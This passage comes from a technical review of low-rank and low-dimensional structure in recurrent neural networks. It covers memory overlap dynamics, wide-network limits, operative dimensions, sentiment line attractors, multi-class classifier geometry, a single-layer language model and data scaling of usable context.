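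The factor of 0.5 is the overlap of the two weight vectors, $\sigma=\frac1d\,n\cdot m$. Once the input has ended, $\kappa(t+1)=\sigma\,\kappa(t)$. Changing a few signs in $n$ changes the overlap and with it the memory:

| $n$ | Overlap $\sigma$ | $\kappa$ after steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

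All three recurrent matrices have rank one and entries of $\pm\tfrac14$. Neither the rank nor the size of the weights determines how long the memory lasts. Small differences in overlap matter most near 1. A memory halves in about 7 steps at an overlap of 0.9 and in about 69 steps at 0.99. Above 1, $\kappa$ grows without limit in a linear network.

### The wide-network limit

In a nonlinear network of rank one, the next $\kappa$ is the average of $n_i\,\varphi(m_i\kappa+w_ix)$ over the units. Suppose each unit's three weights are drawn together from one fixed distribution, independently of the other units. By the law of large numbers, the average converges to a fixed value as the width $d$ grows, and its fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. If one unit's contribution has a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.25 at width 16, 0.09 at width 128 and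 0.03 at width 1,024.

Widening such a network only means drawing more units from the same distribution, so the equation for $\kappa$ barely changes. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect a description of a small recurrent network to hold in a wider one. It even suggests that the description fits wide networks better, since they have less sampling noise.

If the weights are jointly Gaussian, the limit has a simple formula. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, derive it for continuous-time networks with the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. With no input present, the effective overlap is

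$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{2}\,s^2\kappa^2}},$$

where $s^2$ is the mean square of the entries of $m$. The denominator grows as the units saturate. Take $\sigma=1.5$ and $s^2=1$. A small $\kappa$ grows, because the effective overlap exceeds 1, and stops growing when the effective overlap has fallen to 1, which happens at $\kappa\approx0.89$ or $-0.89$. The network can therefore hold one bit, and the formula contains no $d$.

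Ger and Barak tested the theory on a task of this kind, in which the network must keep reporting the sign of the last input pulse. Ten equations for the overlaps between the weight vectors closely reproduced how the full network's error fell during training.

An error of 0.03 can still matter. Suppose a linear network needs an overlap of exactly 1, but its random draw falls one standard deviation short. The overlap is 0.97 at width 1,024, so the memory halves in 23 steps, and 0.75 at width 16, so it halves in fewer than three. With randomly drawn weights, a memory that has to last $T$ steps therefore needs a width of roughly $T^2$ or more. Training can remove this requirement by adjusting the overlap directly, but then the units' weights are no longer independent draws and the simple argument no longer applies.

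Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) extend the infinite-width limit to trained weights in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*. Their training rule adds random noise and slightly shrinks the weights at every update. They trained networks to produce a cosine wave over ten steps after a single pulse, then measured how similar the activity was at each pair of time steps, averaged over units. The infinite-width prediction matched these measurements more closely as width increased, and it was already accurate at large finite widths.

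### Where the limit fails

In this argument, the rank $R$ stays fixed while the width $d$ grows. If the rank grows too, each inner product picks up interference from the others. Two unrelated weight vectors overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$ by chance, and $R$ such terms add up to about $\sqrt{R/d}$. At width 1,024, this is 0.06 for a rank of 4 but 0.5 for a rank of 256. If the rank stays at a constant fraction of the width, the interference doesn't shrink as the width grows.

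Computations combined in one network can also interfere with each other. Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, added together two low-rank components, one producing an oscillation and the other a two-state memory. The stronger component suppressed the weaker one. When they added many weaker components to a dominant one, the dominant computation became unstable and the activity fluctuated chaotically.

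The limit also holds the task fixed, and a task with more to remember generally needs a higher rank at any width. But the rank can vary even for a fixed task. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied linear networks that receive one number and must reproduce it after a delay. The best recurrent matrix for keeping weights small has rank one and holds the number along a single direction. To keep activity low, it is better to pass the number through a chain of directions, starting tiny and amplifying it at each stage so that it peaks when the network must output it.

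For a delay of $\tau$, the total activity cannot fall below $\tau/d$, and a chain through all $d$ directions comes within a constant factor of this bound. Each additional unit lets the network lower its activity further by lengthening the chain, so minimising activity makes the rank grow with the width even though the task stays the same. Qian and Pehlevan also show that gradient descent from small initial weights finds the rank-one solution, so the usual way of training favours low rank, although a different objective can favour high rank. The chains are fragile because they amplify noise along with the signal.

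The remaining assumption is about how the weights are distributed. When Valente and colleagues fitted rank-one networks to recordings from two monkeys, the weights had heavy tails, with very large values in a minority of units. In one monkey, they could switch off 570 of the 727 model neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. An average over the remaining 157 fluctuates by about 0.08, roughly twice as much as an average over all 727 would. If the share of important units shrinks as a network gets wider, the fluctuations shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt d$.

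Ger and Barak found that with small learning rates, the weights stayed close to Gaussian throughout training. With larger rates, or with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the weights drifted away from Gaussian and the ten equations no longer matched the simulations. In those cases the weights can't be summarised by their overlaps, but the reduction to $R$ inner products still works because it holds for any distribution of the weights.

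Whether there is any learned structure depends on how the weights are scaled. Bauer and colleagues scale the output weights as one over the width, so the hidden layer keeps learning at any width. Under the more common scaling, with all weights in proportion to one over the square root of the width, the recurrent weights of an infinitely wide network stay at their random starting values.

### A trained network that adds on a clock

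These arguments assume low-rank weights, but ordinary training does not limit their rank. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* examines a single-layer tanh network with 256 hidden units that learned addition modulo 113. Its input is two numbers and an equals sign, and its output is the sum. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and could solve the rest after about 4,000 of 20,000 passes through the training set.

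The analysis uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products along mutually perpendicular directions. Each of these components has a size, called its singular value, and keeping the $k$ largest gives the closest possible matrix of rank $k$. The network kept 100 per cent accuracy with 12 components in each of the input matrix, the output matrix and the table that turns numbers into vectors. The recurrent matrix needed 32. Keeping only the remaining components reduced accuracy to 0.885 per cent, or one in 113, which is the rate expected from guessing.

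The figure of 12 arises because the network represents a number $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$ for six frequencies $\omega=2\pi k/113$, which gives twelve dimensions. Adding 113 to a number changes each angle by a whole number of turns, so the network needs no separate step to reduce sums modulo 113. The final hidden state contains the cosine and sine of $\omega(a+b)$, and fits to these curves had relative errors of 0.3 to 1.7 per cent.

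A single frequency would identify the answer in principle, but only by a small margin. If the output layer scored each candidate $c$ by $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, the right answer would get 1 and the closest wrong one 0.998. Several frequencies together separate them better, because a wrong candidate that scores well on one frequency scores badly on another. The network also has more frequencies than it needs. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher, and removing two together did no harm. Removing three reduced accuracy to 87.3 per cent, and removing four reduced it to 28.3 per cent.

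The number 32 has no such explanation. The components pair off neatly with the six frequencies in the output matrix but not in the recurrent matrix. The guessing result doesn't settle the matter either. It seems to come from cutting all the matrices together, and losing only the leading components of the output matrix would probably cause it.

The structure held with larger training sets. With 30 to 70 per cent of the pairs, networks used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of the three smaller matrices was always twice that number. But every network had 256 units and the same modulus, so we can't tell whether the figure of 32 would hold with 1,024 units. The sequences are also only three items long, so we can learn little from this network about long memories.

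### Large weights and useful weights

Counting singular components can overstate how many inner products a network needs, because a large component may be of little use. For example, if a recurrent matrix multiplies one unit by 10 and another by 1, but the first unit is always zero, the first component accounts for 99 per cent of the squared weight and has no effect.

Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, found this problem in networks of 100 tanh units trained on two tasks, with 20 random starts for each task. In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must report whether the cued signal is positive or negative on average. In the other task, it produces a sine wave of a requested frequency. In their example networks, restoring the original performance took 88 singular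 components for integration and 86 for the sine wave. Yet fewer than ten dimensions contained over 95 per cent of the variance in activity.

Adding components in order of size did not improve performance steadily. One network handled two kinds of trial well with the first 60 components. Adding the 61st slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, which made the network answer every trial of one kind incorrectly.

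Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by how much removing each one from the recurrent matrix $W$ changes the next state. Removing a direction $a$ replaces $W$ with $W-a\,a^{\top}W$. If $r$ is the activity the units pass on at a given hidden state, the recurrent input changes by $a\,(a\cdot Wr)$, which is largest when $a$ points along the recurrent input $Wr$. So they collected the recurrent inputs at many typical states and found the directions that account for most of them, which they call operative dimensions. Fifteen of these dimensions restored performance on integration, and 29 restored it on the sine wave.

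The network's activity uses only part of the matrix, which helps explain how the matrix can look high-dimensional while the network behaves as if it had low rank. Which part it uses depends on the data. When Krause and colleagues chose hidden states at random instead of along typical trajectories, the dimensions they found worked much less well. Dimensions from trials with one cue also performed poorly on trials with the other. New inputs can push the hidden state into regions where other weights matter, so a low-rank description that is accurate on one dataset may leave out weights that a broader dataset would use. Krause and colleagues found similar results on images of digits presented as sequences, but left open whether the approach extends to harder problems.

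### Fitting a low-rank substitute

Valente and colleagues' method, Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories (LINT), records a trained network's activity and trains a new network of chosen rank to reproduce it, unit by unit. Rank one was enough for context-dependent integration. Truncating the original matrix by singular value required rank four or five for similar accuracy, and a much higher rank under other training settings. Rank two was enough for a task that involves judging whether two stimuli match.

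A substitute might copy the original network's activity but not its mechanism, so Valente and colleagues tested whether the mechanism matched. In the rank-one network they found two groups of units whose sensitivity depended on the cue. Each cue pushed one group towards the flat part of the tanh curve, where a unit hardly responds to further input. Silencing one group spoiled performance under one cue but not the other. Silencing the same units in the original full-rank network had the same effect. The substitute had revealed two groups that were not visible in the original network's weights.

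LINT recovers individual weights less reliably. When Valente and colleagues applied it to 512-unit networks with known low-rank weights, the recovered weights correlated only 0.39 to 0.57 with the true ones, although the activity matched closely. This can happen because, as the derivation above shows, a vector $n_r$ affects the dynamics only through its inner products with the $m$ vectors and the input vectors, so any part of it at right angles to all of these has no effect. Removing those parts raised the correlations to between 0.93 and 0.99 on three of the four tasks, and to 0.63 on the matching task.

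The number of inner products a network uses thus depends on the method of counting:

| Network and task | Largest singular components | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Valente and colleagues, context-dependent integration | 4 or 5, more in other settings | 1 (new weights fitted to activity) |
| Krause and colleagues, context-dependent integration | 88 of 100 | 15 (operative dimensions) |
| Krause and colleagues, sine wave | 86 of 100 | 29 (operative dimensions) |
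| Modular addition | 32 of 256 | Not tried |

The results of 1 and 15 on similar tasks are compatible because the two methods measure different things. LINT fits new recurrent and input vectors, so its rank of one describes the simplest network with the same activity. Operative dimensions have to come from the trained matrix, and 15 is the number of directions in that matrix that must be kept.

### The random part that training leaves behind

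Most of the excess in the first column probably comes from initialisation. Before training, the recurrent weights are random, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt d$. A rank-one part whose vectors have entries of about 1 contributes about $1/d$ to each weight. At width $d = 1{,}024$, the random weights are about 0.03 and the rank-one contribution is about 0.001, so the rank-one part makes up about a thousandth of the total squared weight.

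The rank-one part can still dominate the dynamics, because its tiny contributions all act in the same direction while the random ones mostly cancel. In this example its singular value is 1, and the random part's singular values range from 0 to about 2. Sorting components by singular value therefore places the learned one among random ones, and a wider network has more of these.

Whether the random part survives depends on the starting weights and how training changes them. Krause and colleagues used no penalty on weight size and found that the recurrent matrix started high-dimensional and stayed so, even though training is known to make low-rank changes. The modular-addition network was trained with a small penalty, which could have shrunk the random part over 20,000 passes.

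The strength of the learning signal also affects the structure of the recurrent weights. Bauer and colleagues trained linear networks of 2,048 units to sort four input patterns into two classes. When the target outputs were small relative to the scale of the weights, the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix looked like those of a random matrix. Above a critical strength, one eigenvalue moved away from the rest, and hidden states at different time steps became aligned. The rest of the matrix still looked random.

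At the extreme, a network can solve its task with random recurrent weights, as in a reservoir network, where training changes only the output weights. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) introduce a parameter in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* that controls how much learning reshapes the recurrent weights, from not at all, as in a reservoir network, to thoroughly. As it increases in nonlinear networks, chaotic, high-dimensional activity gives way to ordered, low-dimensional activity that continues correctly beyond the trained period. They also trained networks to reproduce a macaque's muscle activity during reaching, and the networks that best matched recordings from its motor cortex were fairly close to the reservoir case.

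If a random part remains, the low-rank part may not work without it. Write the recurrent matrix as $W_0+\frac1d\,m\,n^{\top}$, where $W_0$ holds the initial weights. Some of the memory can then travel from $m$ through $W_0$ and reach $n$ one step late. Let $c=\frac1d\,n\cdot W_0m$ be the strength of this detour, and ignore longer ones. In a linear network without further input,

$$\kappa(t+1)=\sigma\,\kappa(t)+c\,\kappa(t-1).$$

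With $\sigma=c=0.5$ and a starting value of 1, $\kappa$ goes 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settles at two thirds, so the memory lasts. Without $W_0$, $\kappa$ halves at each step and decays to zero. Gradient descent passes errors back through $W_0$ to compute its updates, so the $m$ and $n$ it learns can be correlated with $W_0$ at any width. If they were independent of $W_0$, $c$ would be about $1/\sqrt d$ and vanish in wide networks.

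The experimental results are also mixed. The modular-addition network ran perfectly on its leading components, and Valente and colleagues could replace whole networks with low-rank ones, but the networks in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* needed more than their low-rank core to be accurate and robust. The most direct test would be to subtract the initial weights and run the network on the learned change alone. Truncating by singular value does not isolate the learned change, because it mixes that change with the initial weights.

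### Structure that activity hides

Even in a purely low-rank network, an exact account of the activity can leave out properties of the weights. A rank-one linear network with one input and one output has four weight vectors: $m$, $n$, the input vector $w$ and the output vector $z$. Its behaviour depends on four overlaps, those of $n$ and $z$ with each of $m$ and $w$, which Ger and Barak call loss-visible. Six further quantities, which they call loss-invisible, have no effect on the output but influence how the network learns. These are the mean squares of the four vectors, the overlap of $m$ with $w$, and the overlap of $n$ with $z$.

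For example, the speed at which gradient descent changes the overlap of $m$ and $n$ depends partly on the sum of their mean squares. If both are 1, the sum is 2. Adding a component to $m$ at right angles to the other three vectors can raise its mean square to 9 without changing the four visible overlaps or the output. The sum is then 10, and this part of the learning runs five times as fast.

Ger and Barak built two networks that differed only in invisible quantities. The networks had identical outputs and identical values for the two coordinates that describe activity in the reduced system, and adding noise to the input did not distinguish them. But when both trained on the same new task, only one got stuck on a plateau for a while. The visible overlaps can therefore fully describe a network's present behaviour but fail to predict how further training will change it.

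The full list of ten quantities does predict the learning. Its length depends on the network's rank but not on its width. With one input and one output, a rank-$R$ network has $2R+2$ weight vectors, which give $(R+1)(2R+3)$ overlaps and mean squares. The total is 10 for rank one, 21 for rank two and 2,211 for rank 32. The modular-addition network needed 32 components in its recurrent matrix.

In nonlinear networks, three of the six invisible quantities affect the output and so become visible. The other three can reflect earlier training. Ger and Barak used their overlap equations to simulate ten pairs of identical networks. They trained one network in each pair on the pulse-memory task and the other on adding up its inputs, then trained both on the same third task. A simple classifier could still identify the first task from the invisible quantities. When they added a little noise to the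 overlaps, its accuracy using the visible quantities was no better than chance.

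## How the number of dimensions grows with the task and the data

Many of the networks described so far have little to remember. The pulse-memory network holds one bit, and the modular-addition network holds one number until the second arrives. Such networks may use few dimensions because their tasks need few, in which case their low dimensionality reflects the tasks rather than a property of recurrent networks. *How the brain might work* (2017) raises the same worry about neuroscience, where the low-dimensional signals researchers record may be an artefact of overly simple tasks.

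Applied to small recurrent networks, the objection runs as follows:

1. The task limits how many dimensions a trained network's activity takes up.
2. Researchers study small networks on tasks that set a low limit.
3. These networks would therefore look low-dimensional however recurrent networks work in general.
4. Demanding tasks, such as predicting text, set a much higher limit, and networks use the extra room.
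5. Low-dimensional descriptions will therefore not carry over to networks trained on demanding tasks.

The first premise would be wrong if a network spread its activity over many dimensions on a simple task, and the fourth would be wrong if a network predicted text well with few dimensions. The third step is weaker than it looks, because a task can allow more than one number of dimensions. The five-factor data of Shai and colleagues could be represented in either 10 dimensions or 242, and the trained networks came much closer to 10.

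### A limit from neuroscience

A theorem supports the first premise. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) examines the maximum number of dimensions that the activity of many recorded neurons can occupy when it is averaged over repetitions of the same task.

When a monkey reaches for a target, the movement lasts a time $T$ of about 600 milliseconds, and the monkey's neural activity traces a path through a space with one axis per neuron. Because activity stays similar to itself for a correlation time $\tau$, the path needs roughly that long to bend into a new dimension. The number of dimensions is therefore at most proportional to $T/\tau$. If $\tau$ were 100 milliseconds, this ratio would be 6, however many neurons the experimenters recorded.

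If the monkey reaches in several directions, the angle of the reach is a second parameter. Activity varies smoothly with the angle too, and the two limits multiply. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) gives the general form. For a task with $K$ parameters, the limit is proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L_k}{\lambda_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the range of parameter $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the distance over which activity stays correlated as that parameter changes.

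Gao and colleagues also surveyed 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, in which researchers recorded 20 to 993 neurons and reported 1 to 12 dimensions. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) concludes that simple tasks probably explain many of these low counts. In such cases, recording more neurons during the same task will not reveal more dimensions.

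The width of a recurrent network corresponds to the number of neurons. If the hidden state varies smoothly with a few task parameters, its dimension has a limit that does not rise with width. The dimension would then stay low at any width, but we would learn little from that, because the same would be true of any sufficiently smooth network.

The theorem is less informative about harder tasks because it sets only an upper limit on dimensionality. A complex task permits high-dimensional activity but doesn't require it. The theorem also applies only to activity averaged over repeated trials. Manley, Demas and colleagues report in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that dimensionality keeps growing with the number of neurons recorded simultaneously. This can be consistent with the theorem, because averaging removes activity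 that differs between trials.

For text, the theorem's limit on the number of dimensions is probably too high to matter. Each word in a sequence acts as a separate parameter, and if each word only doubled the limit, 20 words would raise it above a million dimensions. If a network that reads text uses few dimensions, the theorem can't explain why.

There is some evidence that the number of dimensions rises slowly as tasks get harder. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) designs networks for four tasks, from telling two inputs apart to context-dependent integration. The activity has more dimensions in the harder tasks, but a recurrent matrix of rank two is enough even for the hardest.

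### Sentiment along a line

The networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained in 2019 to classify reviews by sentiment are a better test because they processed real text. The team used plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, and two simpler gated designs, the GRU and the UGRNN.

To see how a trained network stored its running tally, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that hardly change when the input is zero. They started from many hidden states from normal operation and adjusted each one to minimise its distance from the state that follows it. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points per network, which lay along a single curve with positive reviews towards one end and negative reviews towards the other. A word such as "amazing" pushed the state one way, "horrible" the other, and neutral words barely moved it. This kind of curve is called a line attractor.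 The state returns to the line if pushed off it, but does not drift along it.

Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update, and the eigenvalues of that rule show how quickly each kind of disturbance fades. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ corresponds to a time constant of

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

tokens (roughly, words), after which a fading disturbance has shrunk to about 37 per cent of its initial size. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest disturbance had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two had about 100, and the others faded faster still. An average review has about 175 words. Over that length, a trace with a time constant of 1,000 keeps 84 per cent of its strength, one with 100 keeps 17 per cent, and one with 10 keeps practically nothing.

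A network can have many units but few dimensions. Each unit responds to a mixture of disturbances, so its activity looks complicated when plotted alone. But most of the mixture fades within a few words, and what remains moves the hidden state along one line, with all the units changing in nearly fixed proportions. Adding units does not necessarily add more slow directions.

The accuracy figures suggest that the task requires little more than keeping a tally. On Yelp reviews, a simple classifier that counts words and ignores their order was right 93.4 per cent of the time, against 95.8 per cent for the best recurrent network. On film reviews, the word counter reached 88.5 per cent, against 88.0 for the best of the four networks. This fits the objection well, since a tally is a single number.

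Still, the low dimension was absent before training, so the text did not force it. The first premise would be more accurate if it referred to what the output requires and to training's tendency to discard the rest.

The line also leaves out part of what the networks do. For the LSTM, the linear rule's prediction of the next hidden state was off by around 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over a review, and the linear version classified much less accurately than the original. The plain network trained on Yelp reviews was a partial exception to the common pattern, because its hidden state also had an unstable oscillation.

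### From a line to triangles and cubes

*The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to more than two classes. The GRUs and UGRNNs had 256 units for real text and 128 for synthetic text. The LSTMs had twice as many values, counting the memory that an LSTM carries alongside its hidden state.

When networks classified news articles into three unrelated classes, their hidden states moved within a flat triangle, with one corner per class. Two dimensions are enough because the output layer turns scores into probabilities using only the differences between them. For example, the scores (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give identical probabilities. A network therefore has to store only two differences rather than three separate tallies, and with $N$ unrelated classes it has to store $N-1$. On synthetic data with up to 10 classes, $N-1$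 dimensions contained more than 95 per cent of the variance.

Networks can use fewer dimensions when the classes are related. Five unrelated classes would need four dimensions, but networks trained on Yelp's five star ratings used two, which corresponded roughly to how positive a word is and how intense it is. Reading "horrible" once therefore had a different effect from reading the milder "poor" several times. Aitken and colleagues could predict the two dimensions from the dataset alone, by counting how often each word occurs in each class and applying a singular value decomposition to the table of counts. Two components explained over 95 per cent of the variance.

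When one text can carry several labels, each label adds one dimension. Three independent yes-or-no labels have eight combinations, and a network with a joint representation, which treats these as eight separate classes, would need seven dimensions. In recurrent networks trained on a very simple synthetic task, the hidden states instead filled a three-dimensional cube, and words relevant to different labels moved the state in perpendicular directions. This is a factored representation, with one dimension per label. On Reddit comments with two emotion labels, the networks used two dimensions, where a joint representation would need three. To see this clearly, Aitken and colleagues had to rebalance the data so that all four label combinations were equally common.

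The labels don't fully determine the number of dimensions. A strong penalty on the size of the weights reduced it, and a weak one could increase it. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* found a larger discrepancy from the $N-1$ rule in networks that sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as adding a song to a playlist. The rule predicts six dimensions, but in networks with 20 hidden units, 95 per cent of the variance took only four dimensions to capture for GRUs and plain networks and five for LSTMs. The number also varied with the number of hidden units and the size of the word vectors.

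| Task | Network | Dimensions if all classes or combinations were unrelated | Measured dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 classes, synthetic text | GRU, 128 units | 2 | 2 (over 97% of variance) |
| 5 star ratings, Yelp reviews | GRU, 256 units | 4 | 2 (over 98%) |
| 2 emotion labels, Reddit comments | GRU, 256 units | 3 | 2 |
| 7 intents, voice assistant | GRU or plain, 20 units | 6 | 4 (95%) |
| 7 intents, voice assistant | LSTM, 20 units | 6 | 5 (95%) |

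The network may still distinguish all seven intents with a count of four dimensions. If six directions had equal variance, the first four would contain only 67 per cent of it, too little to reach the threshold, so the variance must be very uneven. The remaining directions may have too little variance to be counted but still separate a few similar intents. Ganguli describes the same dependence in brains in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, saying that dimensionality reflects both the complexity of the task and how the brain encodes it.

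These studies support the first premise, allowing for the details of training. They don't settle the fourth, because a ten-class task is still easy. Aitken and colleagues note that adding up evidence can't solve language modelling by itself, though it may still be a useful component.

### A language model with one layer

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, describes a network that predicts text with a single recurrent layer. It has about 130 million parameters and a state of 2,496 units. If $s_{t-1}$ is the state left by the previous token and $e(x_t)$ is the vector for the new token, the update has two stages:

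$$g_t=a_t\odot s_{t-1}+W\,e(x_t),\qquad s_t=b_t\odot g_t+F(g_t)+\mathrm{read}(M_t,g_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates $a_t$ and $b_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each entry is kept. The network recomputes them at each token. $F$ is a feedforward network with 6,656 inner units. $M_t$ is a separate memory of 15 tables, each containing 128 by 256 numbers. At each token, the network stores a link from its previous state to its current one in these tables, and older contents fade. A linear layer then turns $s_t$ into scores for 32,000 possible next tokens.

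A plain recurrent network has one $d$-by-$d$ matrix where this model has the gates and $F$. The gates let an entry persist without passing through a matrix, and $F$ does much more computation per step. The memory makes the biggest difference for interpretation because it stores 491,520 numbers outside the hidden state, so an analysis of the hidden state covers only part of what the model carries forward.

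The model predicts text reasonably well. Its perplexity on web text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 18.06. A 12-layer transformer with the same number of parameters did better, at 16.05. A version of the model without the memory but with a wider state of 3,184 units did worse, at 23.51.

Wang collected 16,000 states and applied principal component analysis. It took 1,131 components to explain 90 per cent of the variance and 2,099 to explain 99 per cent, which is 45 and 84 per cent of the width. Every unit was active, and the units were nearly uncorrelated with one another. The participation ratio, a measure that needs no threshold, was 398. If $\mu_i$ is the variance along component $i$, this ratio is

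$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\mu_i^2},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ components share the variance equally. By any of these measures, the state is far from the two or three dimensions of a sentiment network.

The classification results suggest that the dimension should be high. Predicting the next token means choosing among 32,000 classes, and the $N-1$ rule would require 31,999 dimensions, more than the state has. Relations between tokens presumably reduce this number, as the order of the star ratings did, but nobody has calculated by how much.

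Even so, the model's states have one simple feature, a large non-zero average. This average is a vector of length 107, while a typical state has length 132. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so this direction would not be among the 1,131 components. When Wang passed the average through the output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were among the most common in English text, such as the comma, "and" and "the". Across the vocabulary, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the tokens' frequencies in the training data. The average therefore looks like a default prediction that each context adjusts.

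Unless this offset is removed, cosine similarity could give a wrong impression of how long the state retains information. The similarity between two states levelled off at about 0.65 and stayed there even when they were 1,500 tokens apart, but two vectors that share only the average would have a similarity of about $(107/132)^2$, or 0.66. With the average removed, the similarity fell from 0.31 for neighbouring tokens to about zero at a distance of 256.

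The offset's purpose is unclear. In a smaller version with 50 million parameters, Wang gave the output layer its own learned offset, which could have supplied the default guess instead, but the average state shrank by only 6 per cent. Wang did not test how removing the average state from the main model would change its predictions.

### What the comparison with text classifiers can show

Wang's model shows that a trained single-layer recurrent network can have a high-dimensional hidden state. Because the model's task was demanding, this also supports the fourth premise of the objection. But the task may not be the cause, since the model also differs from the text classifiers in width, design and training data. Wang trained each configuration only once and ran no other one-layer design for comparison. The amount of training data is also uncertain, because the stated number of steps implies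 about 2.6 billion tokens, while the paper's list of limitations gives about 20 billion.

Two further experiments would separate these causes. The first would train the same architecture to classify sentiment and test whether its state collapses onto a line. The second would train it on the same text at several widths. If the task sets the dimension, the number of components should eventually stop growing as the width increases. If the number stays near 45 per cent of the width, the figure of 1,131 reflects the size of the network more than it reflects language.

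A factored state can also have a high dimension count. If text had 500 factors that each needed a two-dimensional plane, a perfectly factored state would take up 1,000 dimensions. A low count was informative in the synthetic experiments because researchers knew the number of factors, which they don't know for web text.

Principal component analysis may also overstate the number of dimensions. An essay in The Transmitter compares neural activity to a printed sheet of paper folded into a crane. The analysis finds three dimensions in the crane, although the sheet has only two, and reading the print requires unfolding it. The 2,496-unit state could likewise lie on a curved surface with far fewer than 1,131 dimensions. Even then, a few flat subspaces like those found in small networks would not describe it.

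### More data and longer dependencies

Adding more examples of an easy task does not necessarily add dimensions. The Amazon collection that Aitken and colleagues used has 600,000 training reviews for each star rating and the Yelp collection has 130,000, yet networks trained on either one to sort reviews into three classes had the same flat, two-dimensional geometry. Language modelling may be different, because a network can learn relationships from a large sample of text that it could not learn from a smaller one.

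In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive how far back these relationships reach. Words close together predict each other better than words far apart. The researchers measured the strongest correlation between two tokens at distance $n$ and found that it is roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.94 for Wikipedia articles.

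Any finite sample also contains accidental correlations. In a sample of $P$ tokens these have a typical size of about $1/\sqrt P$. A model can learn to use a dependency only if it stands out from this noise. Setting the two sizes equal gives the longest usable distance,

$$n^{-\beta}\approx P^{-1/2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

With the measured exponents, ten times as much data extends the usable context by a factor of about 3.7 for the stories and 3.4 for Wikipedia. Doubling the usable context takes three to four times as much data.

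The theory also predicts how quickly a model's loss (its average prediction error) should fall as the training sample grows. Some uncertainty about the next token remains however long the context is, and the rest shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$ as the context gets longer. If a model quickly learns to use everything within its usable context, its loss above that minimum should be proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. The exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ is 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia, and transformers trained on growing samples improved at rates consistent with both. Context at a given distance also began to improve predictions only once the sample reached about the size that the theory predicts. These tests covered usable contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models train on far more data with much longer contexts.

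The theory is about prediction error, not hidden states. It takes three further inferences to conclude from it that a recurrent network needs more dimensions when it trains on more text.

The first assumption is that recurrent networks also benefit from longer dependencies as the data grow. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their theory to fail for shallow networks, which would learn too slowly within the usable context. They leave open whether it covers state-space models, a modern relative of recurrent networks. A single-layer recurrent network is shallow at each token but deep when unrolled over the sequence, so it isn't clear whether the theory applies to it.

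The second inference is that the network stores the additional information in its hidden state, which is the only place a plain network can store it. Wang's model could store it in the separate memory instead. Nine of the 15 tables in that memory retain information for 5 to 322 tokens, but Wang did not test whether the model uses them for long-range prediction.

Whether remembering more of the past takes more dimensions depends on what the network remembers. A sentiment network adds evidence from anywhere in a review to the same running total, so a longer review doesn't require more dimensions. In Sharma's delay task, the network must keep each input separate from the others until it is needed, so a longer delay does require more. Text contains both kinds of information. A network can track a document's topic with a running total, but it has to keep each character's name distinct from the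 other names.

If all three inferences hold, a network trained on a small corpus will look simpler than an identical network trained on a large one, and researchers who study only the first will miss structure that the second has learned. None of these studies made that comparison. A direct test would train one architecture on growing samples of the same corpus and count the dimensions it uses each time. If the count stayed flat while predictions that depend on distant words kept improving, the network would be storing longer dependencies without using more dimensions.

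## Writing the weights by formula instead of training

Counting dimensions tells researchers about a network that training has already produced. An analytic construction starts from the other end, and it can establish three different things:

- existence, meaning that a network of a certain size can do the task
- cheap computation, meaning that a procedure finds suitable weights at an affordable cost
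- correspondence, meaning that a trained network does the task in the same way

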